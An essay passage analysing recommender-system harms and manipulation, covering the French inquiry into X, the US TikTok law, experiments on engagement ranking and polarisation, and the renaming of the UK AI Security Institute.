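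By then the case covered much more than the feed. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine suspected offences, including complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, and sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial linked to X's chatbot, Grok. A court could therefore convict X without ruling on its ranking. Prosecutors have not published technical evidence that anyone altered the ranking for political ends.

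According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section called in August, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to face formal investigation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the judges had taken that step. In October, HotNews.ro's *Franța îl acuză pe Elon Musk de „campanii masive de hărțuire online”* reported that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had separately accused Musk of running harassment campaigns against European leaders and exploiting X's virality to influence national debates, but anyone with a huge following could do that without altering how X ranks posts.

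### Can owners tamper with their own system?

French law leaves this unclear. Article 323-1 of the Penal Code punishes people who enter a system fraudulently. Article 323-2, in the 2015 text that the Council of Europe reproduces, punishes hindering or distorting how a system operates and does not mention unlawful entry. Read literally, it could apply to the system's owner.

An earlier judgment, *Arrêt n°2790 du 7 janvier 2020 (18-84.755)* (2020), points the other way. It concerned software that let pharmacists delete cash sales from their records before closing the accounts. Tax officials wanted to prosecute the companies behind it for supplying a hacking tool. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, rejected this, holding that system-tampering offences do not apply to people who have the right to access and change data and who delete some of it without hiding this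 from the system's other users.

X could argue that it, too, had the right to change its own software. Prosecutors could answer that X hid the changes from the feed's users. But the judgment was about deleted records and does not establish that secretly changing a ranking is a crime.

In a separate inquiry into TikTok, which covers the same tampering offence, the Parquet de Paris (2025) said it would compare how the algorithm works with how TikTok presents it to users. This is a more workable test than whether a feed is biased, since every ranking favours some posts over others. Under this test, a feed could promote its owner's politics openly, but not secretly while claiming to be neutral.

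### The American law on TikTok

The United States acted against an owner it considered hostile before anyone had shown that the owner had manipulated TikTok's feed. A law passed in April 2024 gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The government argued that China could demand data on TikTok's 170 million American users and could covertly change what they saw. It acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated the feed in the United States.

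A federal appeals court accepted both reasons in December 2024. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, but relied only on the risk to users' data, concluding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, welcomed the Court's decision not to rely on the fear of manipulation: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" Newspapers also choose their stories without explaining every choice, and a government that could punish a feed for hidden bias could use the same power against a newspaper it disliked.

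President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the law, and in January 2026 TikTok moved its US feed into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to the venture, which said it would retrain it on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The law bars the US business from cooperating with its former owner to operate a recommendation algorithm. Critics questioned whether a licence met that condition, but Trump had already declared that the plan met it.

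Retraining a model replaces the numbers it has learned from data, but does not by itself change the filters or weights that engineers set by hand. A deliberate bias would be easy to put there, so ruling one out also requires inspecting the code.

Within days of the change in ownership, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos that criticised the Trump administration, and California's governor announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. The restructuring had changed who could manipulate the feed, but users still could not check whether anyone was doing so.

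### Which definitions survive

Defining an attack as something done without permission covers break-ins, stolen passwords, staff who misuse their access, and fake accounts wherever a platform's terms forbid them. But the platform's owner writes those terms, so under this definition the owner can never attack the users. The owner can also declare an effect intentional, as Twitter did with the CVE entry. The definition therefore mainly protects the owner.

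A definition based on deception works better if it is more specific. Someone attacks a recommender if they mislead the system or its users about who is acting, why, or how the ranking works, in order to change what other people see. This covers fake profiles, secretly paid reviews, and an owner who promises a neutral feed and then secretly biases it. It excludes fans, shared blocklists, honest bad reviews, and people who watch random videos to protect their privacy.

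This definition also excludes the crowd that openly blocks a critic, because nobody has misled the recommender. The blocking may still be harassment, and a platform can have good reason to stop it. The CVE entry still makes sense, because a design can be vulnerable even if some of the people who exploit it are not attackers.

Whether an owner's influence over its own recommender counts as an attack depends on what the owner has told users. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, since a company that says nothing specific about its ranking cannot contradict itself. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by requiring platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders. Checking whether a feed matches its description still requires the kind of access that X refused to give the French authorities.

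## Does a security framing leave out harms to society?

A feed can have no fake accounts, describe its ranking honestly and still make its users angrier at one another. Nobody has attacked it, so a security team would have nothing to report. Critics of the security framing, which treats a system's risks as a matter of protecting it from adversaries, think this gap is serious. Their argument has four premises:

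1. Security work looks for an adversary.
2. Some harms arise when a recommender works as its owner intends.
3. These harms may be as large as the harms from attacks.
4. Attention and money go to the risks that fit the framing.

If all four are true, a government that treats recommenders mainly as a security problem will probably neglect some of the largest harms they cause.

### Vulnerable users and neglected machines

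In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues want to change what "vulnerable" means. They point out that laws mostly use the word for people with particular characteristics, such as children, while security guidance uses it for the system. They argue that a recommender's design can make any user vulnerable. Dieting videos may do most viewers no harm, but a feed full of them could worsen someone's eating disorder. In their view, the security sense of the word calls for strong protection against attackers but ignores large-scale effects on society.

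This argument is about definitions and doesn't show how common such harms are. The wider meaning is also harder for engineers to apply. They can test whether a recommender is vulnerable to fake profiles by adding some and measuring the hit ratio, but there is no equally standard test for whether a feed harms its users.

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who co-founded the video-rating project Tournesol, and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a computer scientist, came to the subject from AI safety. Their 2019 book, *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, argued for making AI "robustly beneficial" and used existing recommenders as a central case. Hoang has since argued that people who fear powerful optimising machines should worry about the most sophisticated ones in use, however modest their task looks. He once noted in support that companies had invested far more in recommenders than in GPT-3, but the growth of language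 models has made that comparison out of date. A common reply is that a general AI could do everything a recommender does and much else, so reasons to fear one don't automatically apply to the other.

Hoang's other argument is that recommenders direct the attention of billions of people, and can therefore worsen other dangers by keeping people from seeing them. He calls important stories that few people see "mute news". Supporters of this view cite a major United Nations climate report that came out in August 2021, just as Lionel Messi was moving to Paris Saint-Germain. The example is not very convincing, since the report made front pages in many countries and newspapers would have covered Messi without any algorithm.

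Both men treat poisoning as one of the reasons recommenders are dangerous, and El-Mhamdi's research includes ways to train a model when some participants send false updates. They object more to the neglect of recommenders than to the security framing.

### What security work looks for

Security researchers mostly look for an adversary. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, trace the split between safety and security to older fields such as nuclear power. The two need different methods because a safety engineer can often reduce average harm under fairly stable conditions, while a security engineer faces an opponent who adapts to each defence. A threat model for X would include people who buy replies, but not the company's own decision about how much a reply should count.

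However, an organisation can do both kinds of work, and Qi and colleagues argue that it should. Of the existing measures, the joint analysis led by ANSSI largely fits the critics' description, but the Digital Services Act also covers harm from a recommender's ordinary design.

### What engagement ranking promotes

Engagement ranking orders posts by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies or shares. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what it promotes on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension saved the first ten tweets in the ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations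 (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary:

| What users rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

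If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile for anger to about the 68th.

The chronological feed contained only accounts the user had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference. Users also liked the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than those in the chronological feed, so the ranking wasn't simply giving them what they wanted. This is good evidence that engagement ranking promoted divisive posts, but weaker evidence of lasting harm, since users reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

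Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking tweets by what users say they want might therefore make feeds more pleasant without making users any fairer to their opponents.

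### Three months without the algorithm

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether switching off ranked feeds makes people less hostile. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. They left others with the usual ranking and compared the groups over three months.

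The change had a large effect on what people did and saw. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, while the chronological group spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the group with the usual ranking. On Facebook, the chronological group saw 43% less uncivil content but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. But the experiment found no significant change in affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters) or in people's views on political issues.

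Two related experiments on Facebook did not measurably change polarisation. One removed posts that other users had reshared, which cut the political news participants saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

These results are evidence against the idea that a quick change to the feed will calm people down, but the feed may still have influenced them earlier. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by the time the experiment began, and that Meta had emergency measures against extreme posts in place before the election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives another explanation, which is that participants' friends still had ranked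 feeds, and these could influence what those friends posted.

Meta's involvement is a further reason for caution. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous but said the company had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta could not block the findings.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of one kind of content instead of the whole feed. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feed before it appeared on screen, so the researchers did not need the platform's cooperation.

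A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension could move any post that had at least four. The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing these posts far down some participants' feeds. For a second group, it spent the week inserting extra ones from other participants' feeds at random positions. Each group had its own control group.

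Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Change to the feed | Exposure to these posts | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. In surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

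The size of the effect is uncertain because both intervals come close to zero. The two results are also hard to reconcile. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, a 23% increase in hostile posts would lower it by about half a degree, not two and a half. The added posts may have been unusually provocative, or chance may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment lasted only a week and did not test whether feelings returned to normal afterwards.

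### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiment only switched ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of their 4,965 US participants had been using X's chronological feed, and the rest had been using the ranked one. The researchers assigned everyone to one feed or the other at random for seven weeks. The table gives the effect of changing feeds in percentage points, compared with people who stayed where they were:

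| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change affected hostility between the parties.

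Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The ranked feed showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Some people who switched to it followed conservative activists they found there, and would have kept seeing them in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Likewise, someone who turns ranking off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to.

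People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, so the algorithm might have had less effect on the majority. The experiment shows that a feed can change political opinions without an outside attacker, but it can't determine whether a change is harmful, since some people would consider a move towards conservative positions a harm and others an improvement.

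### Where the experiments conflict

Gauthier's results and the Meta study conflict less than they first appear to. Both studies found no effect on political attitudes from switching ranking off, and only Gauthier and colleagues tested switching it on. The platforms also differ, since X is more political than Meta's.

Hostility between the parties changed in Piccardi's experiment but not in the other two, which is harder to explain. One reason may be that switching feeds changes many things at once, while Piccardi's extension nearly eliminated one kind of post. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these differences could have cancelled out.

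The effects of a feed switch may also be too small to detect. If warmth changes in proportion to exposure, a chronological feed with a quarter fewer hostile posts would raise warmth by about half a degree. An experiment with the precision of Piccardi's would need roughly 20,000 people to detect that reliably. Alternatively, Piccardi's effect may be real but wear off within weeks. Repeating the experiment for three months and surveying people again later would help distinguish these explanations.

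Fairly good evidence therefore supports the premise that a recommender can do harm without an attacker, if harm includes making people angrier while they scroll. The evidence that it makes them more hostile in the long term is mixed.

### Are these harms as large as attacks?

Nobody has measured both kinds of harm on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to convert between the existing measures. Akesson and colleagues estimated that fake reviews cost shoppers in a mock shop 12 cents per dollar, while Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth in degrees.

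Critics of the security framing mostly base their argument on the number of people exposed. Suppose an influence campaign reaches 100,000 voters and persuades 1% of them, while a feed's ordinary ranking reaches 50 million and sways 0.1%. The campaign would change 1,000 votes and the ranking 50,000. These figures are invented, and an effect as small as 0.1% would be almost impossible to confirm, because in an evenly split electorate an experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to detect it reliably.

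The same difficulty applies to attacks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on polarisation. If six weeks of political advertisements did so little, a few thousand fake accounts may not change much either. No one has shown how many votes the alleged TikTok campaign in Romania changed. Anyone who dismisses the harm from ordinary ranking because its average effect is small or unproven should apply the same standard to manipulation.

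Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the person with an eating disorder in Nyhan and colleagues' example. The polarisation experiments did not test for such harm. So ordinary ranking may well do as much harm as attacks, but the evidence doesn't show that it does.

### How the UK's AI Safety Institute changed its name

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on risks such as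 chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, objected that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact also criticised the change.

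Kyle replied that his department already dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament, he said the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description and with The Independent's report that the institute's remit had included wider effects on society.

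The Fairness Innovation Challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in government funding, while the institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million. This funding gap existed when the institute still had "safety" in its name, so the security framing did not create it. The institute also continued to study some social questions. In 2025, its researchers published large experiments on how well chatbots can persuade people about politics.

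The new name did not limit the institute to studying attackers, either. Kyle wrote in his letter that risks may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The government ruled out certain subjects, some of which can involve an adversary. Neither the institute nor the competition was mainly about recommenders, so the case is little evidence of how much research on feeds Britain lost, if any.

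US research programmes give clearer evidence that a label can determine what gets funded. Qi and colleagues describe a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme on defences against deception. But the first programme excluded security research under a "safety" label, which is the opposite of what the critics fear, and these examples don't show that research on social harms gets less funding overall.

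### Should security extend to speech?

One defence of a narrow remit is that it is manageable. A team can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, or whether 500 fake accounts can push a video up a feed, and can tell when a fix has worked. It would struggle to decide when a society is too polarised. This is a good reason for one team to specialise, but it leaves open Birtwistle's question about who deals with everything else.

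Others worry about what governments might do if they treated divisive speech as a security threat. Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to justify measures people would not normally accept. Once officials describe hostile posts as an attack on democracy, they can more easily treat the citizens who write them as attackers. China's rules on recommenders show the risk, since they combine bans on fake accounts with a duty to promote "mainstream" values.

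The danger depends partly on the remedy. Piccardi's experiment provides the most direct evidence that changing a feed can reduce hostility, but someone has to decide which posts to rank lower. The software classified about a third of political posts in participants' feeds as hostile, and one of its eight criteria was support for undemocratic candidates. A platform could offer such a filter to users who want it, but if a government required it for everyone, officials would influence which political opinions people see.

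Rules about the ranking formula are less intrusive because they apply regardless of a post's content. For example, a regulator could limit how much weight the formula gives replies, or require platforms to let users switch ranking off. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that letting users switch ranking off may do little for people who have used the ranked feed for years. Turning it off by default for new accounts might do more.

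Governments can also act on harms without calling them security threats. They regulate cigarettes and unsafe toys to protect health and consumers, without claiming that an enemy is behind them. Treating social harm from feeds the same way would avoid some of the dangers of securitisation, but officials could still misuse any power over what people see.

### Do fake engagement and divisive posts share a cause?

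A ranking formula that rewards replies rewards them whether they come from angry readers or hired accounts. Here is a simplified version of X's formula that counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 27 | Score, reply weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite post | 10% | 0.2% | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| Insult to the other party | 4% | 1.0% | 0.310 | 0.070 |
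| Advertisement with bought replies | 3% | 0.7% | 0.219 | 0.051 |

The insult and the advertisement both rank above the polite post with the higher weight and below it with the lower one. The probabilities are invented, but the higher weight is the one reported for Twitter's 2023 code.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer some evidence that replies have this effect. They compared the values expressed in 715 US users' feeds with the users' personal values, such as tradition or care for others. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with a correlation of 0.30, but the values X's ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

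Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, while Democrats' replies tended to go to posts that didn't. Replies were 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but if each reply counted 27 times as much as any other engagement, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. People may therefore be training their feeds to show them more of the posts they argue with. Epstein and colleagues caution that they have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement comes from 149 people.

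Studies also differ on whether hostility itself attracts engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that hostility towards political opponents was associated with more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but their data could not establish the cause. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking may favour political posts as a whole, including hostile ones.

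Some attackers exploit both problems at once. *Troll and divide* links troll accounts, which pose as ordinary users to provoke people, to their polarised language. If such posts draw replies from real people, the trolls don't have to buy engagement, and removing their accounts would leave the genuine replies in the system.

Security problems and harms to society overlap only partly. Fake accounts that promote a saucepan in an online shop are unrelated to political anger, and perfect fraud detection would not stop genuine users from arguing. If X gave replies less weight in its ranking, sellers of fake engagement could switch to likes.

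A remedy for a recommender's harm to society can make the system easier to attack. Milli and colleagues suggest giving more weight to what users say they want to see, but few people answer surveys or press feedback buttons, so each response would count for more. Fake accounts can press those buttons too. In an experiment with a "Not Interested" button, De Toni and colleagues showed that a few dozen coordinated users can make other people's rankings worse. A platform that ranks by stated preferences would therefore have to protect them from manipulation at least as carefully as it protects clicks.
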